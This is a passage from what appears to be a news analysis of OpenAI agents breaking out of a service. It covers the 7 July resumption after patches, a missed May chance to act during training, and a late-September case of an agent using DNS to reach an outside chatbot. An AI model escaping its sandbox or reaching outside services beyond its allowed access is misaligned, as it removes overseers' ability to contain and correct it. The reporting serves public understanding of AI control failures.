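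The decision to resume on 7 July looks like the most avoidable mistake. Responders had fixed the flaws they knew about in a service that agents had just broken into, and then gave new agents access to it. Detecting a failure reduces the risk from repeated attempts only if the agent can't try again under much the same conditions.

The late-May sighting may have been the best opportunity to act, because the research model was still in training or about to start. Action then could have closed the route and kept the model from learning to use it. This is harder to establish, since OpenAI hasn't published exactly when each part of the training took place or what the internal team told its managers.

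Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the US law against computer intrusion, and compares the incident to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988.

OpenAI's changes didn't close every route out. Green reports that in late September, OpenAI caught an agent using the domain name system, again an apparently minor network function, to reach an outside chatbot. This time, OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model.
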